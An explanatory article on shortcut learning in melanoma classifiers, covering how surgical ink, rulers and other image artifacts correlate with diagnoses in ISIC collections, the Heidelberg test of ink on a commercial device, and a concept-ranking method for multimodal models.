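# Skin markings, rulers and dressings as shortcuts in dermatology classifiers

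## Skin images, melanoma scores and what a shortcut is

Melanoma classifiers are programs that take a photograph of a spot on the skin and return a malignancy score between 0 and 1, which should be high for melanoma and low for a harmless mole. Developers train them on thousands of photographs that already carry a diagnosis. Many of these photographs also show surgical ink, a ruler, a coloured sticker, the dark rim of a lens or bubbles in a layer of gel. Some classifiers change their scores when one of these things enters the picture, even though the lesion stays the same. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut when a classifier relies on it because it correlated with the diagnosis in the training photographs, but it doesn't predict the diagnosis in photographs from elsewhere.

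Horton, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma*, attribute about 75% of skin cancer deaths to melanoma, though it makes up only 1% of diagnosed skin cancers. They put five-year survival above 99% when surgeons remove the tumour before it spreads and at 49% once it has reached distant parts of the body.

### What a dermatoscope shows

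Glare from the skin's surface hides the pigment underneath. A dermatoscope is a magnifier with its own light source that cuts out this glare, and dermoscopy is viewing or photographing skin through one. Polarised dermatoscopes need neither skin contact nor fluid, while non-polarised ones always need both (Thompson, 2020, *A comparison of polarised and nonpolarised dermoscopy*). With the contact type, the doctor presses a glass plate onto the skin over immersion oil, alcohol gel or water (Tierney and Tidman, 2020, *Dermoscopy is a valuable diagnostic aid in primary care*), and this fluid appears in the photographs.

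A nevus, or benign mole, is the lesion that doctors most often confuse with melanoma. Both consist of pigment cells, so doctors tell them apart by how orderly the pigment looks. Under magnification, many lesions show a pigment network, a honeycomb of brown lines around paler holes. They may also have dots (under 0.1 mm across), larger round globules, and streaks that project from the edge. *Automatic Localization of Five Relevant Dermoscopic Structures Based on YOLOv8* describes dots as regular when they sit in the centre of the lesion or on the lines of the network; dots and globules that vary in size, shape, colour or distribution suggest melanoma. Horton and colleagues also list asymmetry, many colours and a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area over part of the lesion) as signs of melanoma.

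Doctors also look at a lesion's border and size. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, note that the classic ABCD rule includes the symmetry and regularity of the border, and that melanomas are usually larger than benign lesions, starting at more than 6 mm. Size is a weak sign on its own, because melanomas can be smaller than 6 mm and inconspicuous, as *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* reports. Some subtypes have none of the typical dermoscopic features, and a firm diagnosis still requires a biopsy.

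### What else gets into the picture

An artifact is anything in the image that is neither lesion nor skin, or that comes from the camera. Ink appears in images because clinicians mark the area of interest on the skin. The usual surgical marker contains gentian violet, a purple dye, but *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) also describes red, blue, green and black marks, sometimes on the lesion itself.

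Images include rulers because a lesion's size matters to the diagnosis and can't be judged from a magnified photograph alone. Some rulers are strips that the photographer lays or sticks beside the lesion, and others are scales superimposed on the image. They appear as straight bars or rows of tick marks. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a bright rectangular ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of images from the public HAM10000 collection. Coloured patches are adhesive markers on the skin near the lesion, recognisable by their strong, even colour and sharp outline.

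Dark corners appear because the instrument's lens is round, the picture is rectangular, and light falls off towards the edge. They range from faint shading to a black circular frame. Contact gel traps air bubbles, which show as small bright circles with crisp rims, and the edge of the gel can form a bright ring. Researchers also count hair as an artifact, although it is part of the patient, because it crosses the lesion and covers what is under it.

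Most research on these classifiers uses the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which works to improve melanoma diagnosis. ISIC describes the archive as the largest public collection of quality-controlled dermoscopic images, with over 500,000.

Two groups have counted artifacts in the images of ISIC's 2019 challenge, a public contest for diagnostic software. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled 19,000 of the images and found hair in 56.8%, gel bubbles in 37.2%, dark corners in 32.7% and rulers in 20.3%. Wegley and colleagues checked all 25,331 and found dark corners in 9,187 (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). The ruler figures may differ because the samples differ, or because Gómez-Martínez and colleagues counted a single visible tick mark as a ruler. Neither set of counts separates melanomas from nevi.

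### From pixels to a score

The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its input is a grid of numbers. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, and with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel that makes 268,203 numbers. The first layer of the network holds many filters, which are small squares of weights. Each filter slides across the image; at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the filter's pattern occurs, which might be an edge or a spot of purple. Later layers apply further filters to these sums and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. At the end the network condenses everything into a list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and computes a weighted total:

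z = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Finally, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a malignancy score between 0 and 1.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer shows the network labelled images, measures how far its scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The same calculation applies to every pixel, whether it shows the lesion, the surrounding skin or ink.

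A classifier labels a lesion suspicious when its score reaches a set threshold. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a commercial device whose manufacturer sets that threshold at 0.50. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions the classifier calls malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions it calls benign. In two Australian clinics, the device flagged 72 of 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%, and scored 139 of 259 other lesions below the threshold, a specificity of 53.7%. For doctors using dermoscopy, Horton and colleagues cite sensitivities of 85–95% and specificities of 73–86%. The comparison is rough because the Australian doctors had already picked out all of those lesions as suspicious, which leaves few obviously benign nevi.

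Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased case scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The device had an AUC of 0.602 in one Australian clinic and 0.615 in the other.

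### What the same ink can do to the figures

In an invented example, a classifier scores five nevi and five melanomas with a threshold of 0.50, and ink adds exactly 0.20 to the score of any image that contains it. The AUC is the fraction of the 25 possible melanoma-nevus pairs in which the melanoma scores higher.

| Which images carry ink | Nevus scores | Melanoma scores | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
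|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.10, 0.32, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.46, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 | 80% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All ten | 0.25, 0.30, 0.52, 0.62, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.98 | 100% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Nevi only | 0.25, 0.30, 0.52, 0.62, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 | 80% | 40% | 0.72 |
| Melanomas only | 0.05, 0.10, 0.32, 0.42, 0.54 | 0.66, 0.80, 0.86, 0.90, 0.98 | 100% | 80% | 1.00 |

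Ink on all ten images shifts the scores uniformly. Specificity halves, but the AUC stays the same because the lesions keep their ranking, so anyone who reported only the AUC would miss the change. Raising the threshold to 0.70 restores the original sensitivity and specificity. Ink on the nevi alone changes the ranking. Seven of the 25 pairs are now in the wrong order, up from one, and no threshold can correct that.

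A shift in scores leaves the AUC unchanged as long as it preserves their order, even if some scores move more than others. If ink adds 1 to the total z of every image, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.73 while a score of 0.95 rises only to 0.98, but the ranking stays the same. Real cases tend to combine a shift in scores with a change in ranking. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), ink cut a commercial classifier's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8% and its AUC from 0.969 to 0.922.

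In the last row of the table, ink appears only on melanomas, so the classifier's response to ink makes it look perfect. A developer whose test images came from a clinic that marks only melanomas would see an excellent result and have no reason to investigate further.

### Why training finds the ink

Suppose a training set has only ten images, and the learner can use only two cues: whether the lesion's border is irregular and whether there is ink.

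| Ink | Border | Melanomas | Nevi | Share that are melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Irregular | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Yes | Regular | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| No | Irregular | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| No | Regular | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

A rule that calls every irregular lesion malignant makes three mistakes (one missed melanoma and two false alarms), while a rule that calls every inked lesion malignant makes two. No rule that combines both cues makes fewer than two, so a learner can minimise its mistakes by following the ink and ignoring the border.

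A learner that outputs scores does much the same. The scores with the smallest average squared error are the shares in the last column. With a threshold of 0.50, the verdict in all four rows is malignant if there is ink and benign if there isn't. The border changes the score but not the verdict. Drawing on a nevus with a regular border raises its score from 0 to 0.50 and changes the verdict from benign to malignant.

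This classifier would still be right on about eight in ten new images from the first hospital. But it would call every lesion malignant at a hospital where nurses ink all lesions before the photograph, and benign at one where nobody uses ink.

A classifier may rely on ink even when the lesion offers better evidence than the border does here. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Shape alone was enough to separate them, but the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the researchers broke the arrangement. They explain that this kind of training picks up any feature that reliably separates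 the classes in the training data, whether or not that feature is part of what makes something a star.

They add that a convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, since its design prevents it from relying on position in this way. It can still rely on ink, because a filter that responds to purple does so anywhere in the image.

### Association, reliance and shortcut

An artifact is associated with diagnosis in a collection of images if it appears more often with some diagnoses than with others. In the ten training images, for example, ink appears on four of the five melanomas and one of the five nevi. A trained model relies on an artifact if its output changes when only the artifact changes. The artifact is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data, the model relies on it, and the model's predictions fail where the association does not hold.

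An artifact can be associated with melanoma without a given model using it, perhaps because the lesions in its training images were easy to tell apart. A model can also rely on an artifact that has no such association. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list the blue-white veil, a sign of melanoma, among the structures that annotators most often confuse with ink. A classifier trained without any images of ink might raise its score for a purple smear because the smear resembles the veil. That would be a serious fault but not a shortcut, and a search of the training data for inked melanomas would find none.

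Gómez-Martínez and colleagues trained a network to label seven kinds of artifact in dermoscopic images, including ink, rulers and patches. A network can therefore detect these artifacts from the pixels, but a melanoma classifier does not necessarily use them.

Any artifact raises four questions: whether it is associated with the diagnosis, whether a model could read it, whether this model uses it, and whether a repair stops that use. It is easy to answer the last one too soon. Suppose the first hospital's staff had also laid a ruler beside each lesion they inked. If someone erased the ink from all ten training images and retrained, the new classifier would ignore ink completely, but it could rely on the ruler instead and make the same two mistakes. This is called displacement, where a repair removes one cue and leaves the model relying more on another that is also not part of the lesion.

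## Why artifacts go together with diagnoses in image collections

Artifacts appear at different rates in photographs of melanomas and nevi because clinicians handle worrying lesions differently, and because large collections pool photographs from clinics with different habits and patients.

### How an artifact comes to carry a diagnosis

Surgeons mark a lesion before they cut it out, and they mostly cut out lesions that look dangerous. If the photograph is taken after the marking, ink will appear on more of the suspicious lesions than of the harmless ones. This could happen even among melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study in which every lesion required excision, mentions a theoretical risk that clinicians outline the more suspicious-looking ones, such as thick melanomas. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts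 used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests whether purple dots sway a model's answers because dermatologists' markings may correlate with the severity of the lesion. Both are suppositions about clinical habit, unsupported by counts.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, class skin markings among the artifacts that can have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the outcome. For example, ink on a lesion can mean that a doctor thought it might be malignant.

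Rulers can also reflect a doctor's opinion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed that rulers were more common in the cancer images of an ISIC dataset, and explained that doctors often want to show a reference for size once they have diagnosed cancer. By what they call a very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure. Their dataset had 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, so on those figures about 23% of the images with a ruler would be malignant, against 11% of all images. If doctors add a ruler because of their diagnosis, its presence can also reflect things they knew that the photograph doesn't show.

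A fixed photography routine can associate an artifact with a diagnosis even if nobody decides whether to include it based on the lesion. *CAMEO* describes a ruler that recurs in one corner of the HAM10000 images, which looks like the product of a standard set-up. Suppose a cancer hospital photographs 80 melanomas and 20 nevi, always with a ruler, while a screening practice photographs 20 melanomas and 80 nevi, never with one. In the pooled collection, 80% of the melanomas have a ruler but only 20% of the nevi do. Within either clinic, the ruler doesn't help distinguish melanomas from nevi, because either every image has one or none does.

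### Measuring an association

The simplest measure of how strongly an artifact is associated with a diagnosis starts from a two-by-two table. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) published manual artifact labels for 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC challenges in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*. Their label "frame" covers dark corners, round black or white surrounds, and black rectangular edges.

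| | Frame | No frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 251 | 749 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |
| Total | 308 | 1,692 | 2,000 |

Of the images with a frame, 81% are malignant; of those without, 44% are. A correlation coefficient condenses the table into one number. With a and b for the malignant images with and without the artifact, and c and d for the benign ones, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

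For frames this gives 194,000 / 721,898, or 0.27. The coefficient φ is 0 if the artifact is equally common in both groups, 1 if it appears on every malignant image and no benign one, and −1 in the opposite case. Researchers usually report Pearson or Spearman coefficients, which both equal φ for yes-or-no variables.

In the same 2,000 images, an artifact's frequency did not indicate how strongly it was associated with diagnosis. Ordinary hair was the most common artifact, appearing in 911 images, but 444 of those showed malignant lesions and 467 benign ones, for a φ of −0.02. Frames were a third as common but had a far stronger association. Rulers lay in between, with 287 malignant and 211 benign images and a φ of 0.09.

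The measured association between an artifact and a diagnosis also depends on how finely annotators divide the labels. Mikołajczyk and colleagues labeled dense hair, which covers much of the image, separately from other hair, and found it on 110 benign lesions but only 50 malignant ones (φ = −0.11). A single label for hair would have made that difference harder to see.

The coefficient also depends on the mix of diagnoses. If only one image in ten were malignant, and frames appeared on the same shares of malignant and benign lesions as before, φ would fall from 0.27 to 0.22. Coefficients from different collections are therefore only roughly comparable.

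### Seven artifacts, labelled by hand

Earlier work had found that networks still classified lesions well above chance when a black box covered the lesion. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) looked for visible artifacts that could explain this. They labelled dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches by hand in 2,594 images from the ISIC 2018 challenge and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for dermatologists. They calculated the Spearman correlation between each artifact and malignancy, with 95% confidence intervals.

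The correlations were modest, and the sample was large enough to estimate them precisely. With 2,594 images, the confidence interval around a small coefficient extends only about 0.04 either way, so even a value of 0.05 would be distinguishable from zero. The two collections also contained different artifacts. The Atlas had no gel borders or patches, so a classifier that learned to rely on patches in ISIC images could not use them there.

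Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, later gave figures for the larger ISIC 2019 collection. They compared melanomas with benign lesions, leaving out two other skin cancers. In a randomly chosen training set, the correlations with melanoma were:

| Artifact | Correlation with melanoma |
|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.142 |
| Dark corners | 0.119 |
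| Gel bubbles | 0.055 |
| Ink | 0.023 |
| Gel border | 0.000 |
| Hair | −0.104 |
| Patches | −0.138 |

The researchers labelled these images automatically, using one network per artifact trained on the 2018 labels. In the 2020 work, similar detectors reached an AUC of 0.98 for both rulers and ink on ISIC images, but only 0.70 for rulers and 0.76 for ink on the Atlas. Some images from unfamiliar clinics may therefore be mislabelled. Random labelling errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the true associations could be somewhat stronger than those in the table.

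In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues offered two explanations for how networks could exploit artifacts so weakly associated with diagnoses. A network might combine many weak cues into a considerable bias. They thought it more probable that the bias comes from subtle differences in equipment or procedure, which people may be unable to see but a network can easily use. They noted that both explanations could be true.

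The 2022 figures allow a rough check on the adding-up explanation. If the seven artifacts occurred independently of one another, the best weighted sum of them would have a correlation with melanoma of 0.26, the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. That is nearly double the correlation for the strongest single artifact, but only about the same as for frames alone in the images that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled. The sum ignores combinations, such as a ruler with dark corners, which a network can also use. The seven visible artifacts could thus give a classifier a real but limited advantage. Hand-labelling can't test the other explanation, because that explanation involves cues that annotators can't see.

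### Masks and labels for ISIC 2019

Wegley and colleagues counted the artifacts in ISIC 2019 and published a mask for each one. Each mask is a black-and-white image, the same size as the photograph, in which white marks where the artifact lies.

Annotators looked through the whole collection for ink and, in an image editor, laid a see-through black layer over each inked photograph and traced the marks in bright green. They marked dark corners by laying a white layer over the photograph and adjusting a black circle until it covered the unshaded centre. Hair and rulers took too much work to trace entirely by hand, so annotators used a neural network called ChimeraNet to make a first version, then corrected it where necessary.

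The annotators met regularly to agree on how to tell ink from debris and where a shadow ends, and they redrew dark-corner masks that were too tight or too loose. In a final audit, three reviewers checked the ink masks and two checked the dark-corner masks, and senior investigators helped to settle disagreements. The audit description lists no reviewers for rulers, so the ruler count depends more on the network. On HAM10000 images, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but that figure overstates its performance because most pixels show neither hair nor ruler. Its Jaccard index, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either, was 0.65.

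Dark corners are about 15 times as common as ink in these counts, but the counts don't show which is the better clue to melanoma. A breakdown by diagnosis would be easy to make, because each mask has the file name of its photograph and ISIC publishes the diagnoses.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper about auditing trained networks, reports correlations with individual diagnoses for a different set of labels, taken from Pahde and colleagues. The correlation is 0.22 between red colour and nevus, 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, and 0.16 between reflections and benign keratosis, a harmless growth. These labels mark 260 images as having a ruler, against 3,445 in the masks. Part of the gap may come from a separate label for "piano-like" rulers. Another part comes from rulers that the labels missed. Pahde and colleagues found some of these when they trained a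 linear classifier on a network's internal features to separate ruler images from the rest, then looked at the highest-scoring images without a ruler label.

With so few labelled images, a small coefficient can conceal a very reliable cue. The same label set has 184 images with band-aids, all of them nevi. Nevi make up about half of ISIC 2019, so the correlation between band-aid and nevus works out at only about 0.08, even though every labelled band-aid marks a benign lesion. The ruler figure needs the same caution. If r is the share of images with a ruler and p the share that are melanomas, then the share of ruler images that are melanomas is

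p + φ √(p(1 − p)(1 − r) / r)

How strongly a ruler predicts melanoma depends on how common rulers are, as well as on the correlation (φ) between the two. Melanomas make up a little under a fifth of ISIC 2019. With 260 labelled rulers, a φ of 0.18 means that roughly 85% of them lie beside melanomas. If rulers appear in 14% of images, as in the masks, the φ of 0.14 that Bissoto and colleagues found in 2022 would mean that only about a third of rulers lie beside melanomas.

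### Weak overall, strong in one clinic

Pooling images from different clinics can hide an association between rulers and diagnosis as well as create one. Suppose two clinics each contribute 100 melanomas and 100 nevi. Clinic A puts a ruler beside lesions that look dangerous. Clinic B puts one beside moles it plans to check again next year, and sends most suspected melanomas straight to surgery without measuring them. Rulers would then be associated with melanoma at clinic A and with nevi at clinic B, and the two associations could cancel out in the pooled images.

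| | Melanomas with ruler | Nevi with ruler | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Clinic B | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | −0.40 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.10 |

The correlation between rulers and malignancy in the pooled collection is only 0.10, so someone checking for shortcuts might dismiss it. A classifier that called every lesion with a ruler malignant and every other lesion benign would be right on 220 of the 400 images, or 55%. But a classifier that could also tell the clinics apart, perhaps by the colour of the light or the shape of the dark corners, could use a ruler as evidence of melanoma in images from clinic A and of a nevus in images from clinic B. It would then be right on 300 images, or 75%, without using any information from the lesions themselves.

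Grouping different lesion types under one label, such as "benign", can hide an association between an artifact and a diagnosis. In a hypothetical collection of 100 melanomas, 100 benign keratoses and 800 nevi, reflections appear on 40% of the keratoses and 5% of the other lesions. The correlation between reflections and melanoma is only −0.04 across all 1,000 images, but −0.42 among the melanomas and keratoses alone. A classifier trained on the full set could learn to use reflections to tell melanomas from keratoses, and a table comparing malignant with benign images would show almost no sign of this risk.

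## Surgical ink and the test of a commercial classifier

Counting artifacts can show that ink tends to accompany a diagnosis, but not whether a trained classifier responds to it. Finding that out requires an insertion test, which scores the same lesion with and without the ink so that any difference in score comes from the ink. The best-known example used a device that doctors could already buy.

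### The Heidelberg study

Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University ran the test between August and November 2018 and published it as *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, which the German company FotoFinder sells and which had approval as a medical device in Europe. The study followed a chance observation that surgical ink seemed to raise the device's scores. Miller and colleagues later tried the same product in Australia. Its classifier uses Inception-v4, a general-purpose convolutional network design, and its developers trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images with diagnoses.

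The researchers photographed 107 nevi, marked the skin with a gentian violet surgical marker and photographed the nevi again. For 23 melanomas, they added the ink digitally to existing photographs, presumably because surgeons had already removed the tumours.

Digital ink is a fair substitute only if the classifier treats it like real ink. To check, the researchers had the classifier score 20 nevi without ink, with real ink and with digital ink. The mean score was 0.15 without ink, and 0.52 and 0.59 with the two kinds of ink. The difference between the two kinds is small compared with the rise both caused, but 20 lesions are too few to rule out a modest difference in how the classifier treats them. All 20 were nevi, so the check doesn't show how digital ink affects the score of a melanoma.

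Finally, the researchers cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink. This gave them three images of each of the 130 lesions.

| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevi called benign (specificity) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |
| Melanomas called malignant (sensitivity) | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Mean score of the nevi | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
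| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The device flagged 39 lesions without ink, of which 22 were melanomas, and 81 with ink, of which 23 were. In a clinic, each extra false alarm could lead to unnecessary surgery. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, because the 95% confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap. The interval is 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it.

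The rise in sensitivity is much weaker evidence because it comes from a single melanoma. The device had already detected the other 22, so there was almost no room for improvement. Even detecting all 23 gives a confidence interval with a lower bound of 85.7%.

The researchers also made heat maps, which colour each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the score. The maps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. The paired photographs are better evidence than the heat maps, because the researchers changed the ink and saw the score change.

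### Why some inked nevi kept their scores

The average does not show how unevenly the scores changed. Some marked nevi kept the same score, and 49 of the 107 still scored below the threshold.

In each version of the photographs, the mean score of the nevi almost equals the share of nevi that the device flagged: 0.16 and 16% without ink, 0.54 and 54% with ink, and 0.03 and 3% after cropping. This would happen if nearly every score were close to either 0 or 1. Intermediate scores could also produce the match, but they would have to do so in all three versions. The ink therefore probably raised the scores of some nevi from near 0 to near 1 and left others near 0, rather than raising every score by 0.38.

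The formula that converts a network's total z into a score can produce this pattern. Two nevi with totals of −9 and −3 have scores of 0.0001 and 0.05, so both look harmless. If ink adds 6 to each total, the totals become −3 and 3, and the scores become 0.05 and 0.95. Only the second nevus becomes a false alarm, because the first one's total started much further below zero.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same amount to every score would have left the AUC unchanged, and it fell. Of the 2,461 possible pairings of the 23 melanomas with the 107 nevi, the number in which the nevus scored higher rose from about 76 to about 192. The effect of the ink must therefore have differed from lesion to lesion. The amount of ink and its distance from the lesion may have mattered. The nevi had real ink and the melanomas had digital ink, which may also have contributed a little.

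### Cropping beat the clean photograph

The researchers cropped the photographs to remove the ink. The device raised 3 false alarms on the cropped images, compared with 17 on the unmarked ones, and still caught every melanoma. At least 14 nevi that it had flagged in the unmarked photographs must have dropped below the threshold after cropping.

Ink can't account for this difference, because neither set of images contained any. Something else around the nevi may have raised their scores. A full dermoscopic photograph includes a good deal of skin and often hair, gel bubbles or dark corners, any of which could have influenced the device. If so, the device depended on the background more broadly, and ink was only the most conspicuous example.

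Cropping also enlarges the lesion. The network takes an input of fixed size, normally 299 by 299 pixels for Inception-v4. A nevus that spans a third of the photograph's width would be about 100 pixels across in that input. After a tight crop it would be nearly 299 pixels across, or about nine times as many pixels in total. The extra detail in the pigment might explain the result. The Heidelberg study changed the background and the magnification together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

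Someone also had to decide by hand where each lesion ended, and the remedy works only if no ink touches the lesion. The researchers recommended avoiding skin markings in images meant for a classifier.

### Where the response to ink came from

Winkler and colleagues suggested that ink might have been more common on the melanomas than on the nevi in the device's training images. But the training set is not public, so nobody outside the company can count the inked images in it.

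The researchers counted ink markings in the public ISIC archive and found them on 2.4% of melanomas and 2.3% of nevi. If the device's training images resembled the archive, ink would have been almost useless as a clue, and relying on it would barely have improved the classifier's performance in training. For a lesion with a 20% chance of being a melanoma, the presence of ink would raise that chance to about 20.7%.

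The archive count doesn't refute the hypothesis either. The company may have collected its images from clinics with different habits. Even equal overall rates can hide an association within one clinic, as with the rulers in the invented two-clinic example.

A classifier could come to raise its scores for ink in at least two other ways. The network may mistake ink for a sign of disease, such as the blue-white veil or the blue-grey pigment within a lesion that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues also list as a lookalike. Or ink may have been so rare in the training images that training did not determine how the network should respond to it. A rise in scores would then be something of an accident, and another network trained on the same images might respond differently.

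These explanations predict different effects for different ink colours. If ink raises scores because it resembles disease, blue and violet ink should raise them more than red or green ink does. If the device learned from its training images to associate ink with melanoma, it should respond most strongly to whatever colour the contributing clinics used. The Heidelberg researchers tested only gentian violet, so their results fit both explanations. Wegley and colleagues traced the outlines of real marks in several colours, and these could be used for a wider test.

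The training hypothesis would be easier to test on a network whose training images the experimenter controls. For *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl superimposed artifact templates on dermoscopic images and trained networks on the HAM10000 collection with and without them. An experimenter could use the same method to add ink only to the melanomas in one copy of a training set and to equal shares of melanomas and nevi in another. If only the network trained on the first copy gave nevi higher scores when they were inked, the imbalance would be the likely cause.

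The Heidelberg study established that Moleanalyzer-Pro relied on ink. Whether the ink was also a shortcut depends on images that the company has not released.

### How far the result extends

Doctors diagnosed the nevi in the study as benign without confirming this by biopsy. This hardly affects the main finding, because if a nevus's score jumps from near 0 to near 1 when someone draws beside it, the classifier is relying on the ink whatever the true diagnosis. It matters more for the specificity figures. Doctors leave a mole in place when it looks harmless, so these moles are probably easier to classify than the cases on which a doctor would want help.

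Miller and colleagues compared the device's specificity of 53.7% on suspicious-looking Australian lesions with American and European studies of the same device, which reported specificities of 78.8–88.9% and sensitivities of 81.6–97.1%. The device's results on the unmarked Heidelberg photographs fall within both ranges. Ink lowered its specificity from a typical European level to below the 53.7% it later reached on the difficult Australian lesions. How ink would affect the scores of those lesions is unknown. Many already scored above the threshold, and the rest may have been closer to it than the Heidelberg nevi were.

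The patients also had fair skin, against which purple ink stands out. The study could not show whether a classifier would respond differently to the same ink on darker skin.

### Ink on other dermoscopy classifiers

Later studies have reused the Heidelberg images as test data. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), for example, uses the pairs to check whether a special form of training makes a network ignore ink. Most researchers don't have such pairs, because making them requires photographing a patient's lesion before and after marking it. They add the artifacts by computer instead.

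In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) inserted one artifact at a time into images with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing random noise. This gave them pairs of images to compare directly. Using three public collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2), they found that classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts.

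This result makes the training hypothesis look less necessary. Ink had almost no correlation with melanoma (0.023) in the ISIC 2019 images that Bissoto and colleagues analysed, yet classifiers in this public-data research responded to it. The comparison is loose because the image collections overlap but are not identical. Classifiers that respond to ink also may not always treat it as evidence of melanoma, since it could raise some scores and lower others.

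An object pasted into a finished photograph doesn't interact with the light that fell on the skin, a weakness that Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) describe for hair in *OASIS*. A classifier might then react to the pasted look of the object. Their simulator avoids this by placing the artifact in a three-dimensional model of the skin before rendering the picture. It can produce rulers, dark frames, hair, blood vessels and calibration charts (coloured spheres near the edge of the image), but not ink. For ink, the 20 nevi from Heidelberg remain useful evidence that a digital mark can have roughly the effect of a real one.

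### Purple dots and a multimodal model

Large multimodal models take images and text and reply in text. A user can show one a photograph of a mole and ask whether it is malignant, without first training it on labelled lesions. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, at Stanford) includes a test of whether ink affects the answer.

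Earlier work had found that a commercial model, ChatGPT-4o, was about equally accurate on lighter and darker skin when it received only a question. When the prompt also contained example photographs with their diagnoses, its accuracy improved on darker skin and got worse on lighter skin. The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT-4o's internals, so they looked for the same behaviour in open models and found a similar pattern in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They wanted to know which visual features the model used in each situation.

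Their method, visual concept ranking, works through a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus terms from dermatology:

1. A separate model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each word matches each photograph.
2. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction in the multimodal model's internal activations that best predicts those matching scores. Moving the activations along this direction v should make the model behave as if the picture contained more of that concept.
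3. The researchers calculate how much the log-probability of the answer "malignant" would change with a small step in that direction. For photograph i, this is the product gᵢ · v, where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the activations. The concept's importance is the average of gᵢ · v over all photographs.
4. They repeat the whole calculation on resampled sets of photographs and keep only the concepts whose importance differs reliably from zero. With 20,000 words, a concept has to reach a p-value below 0.0000025.

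The method measures what the model responds to, which a simple correlation between concepts and answers would not. If most inked lesions in a set of photographs are malignant, an accurate model that ignores ink will still predict malignancy more often when ink is present. To test whether their method avoids this error, the researchers trained models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes in which one feature counted against the positive label, then tested them on pictures where that feature accompanied the label. Concept ranking found the true direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation. Concept ranking failed on features defined by their position in the image, such as left and right.

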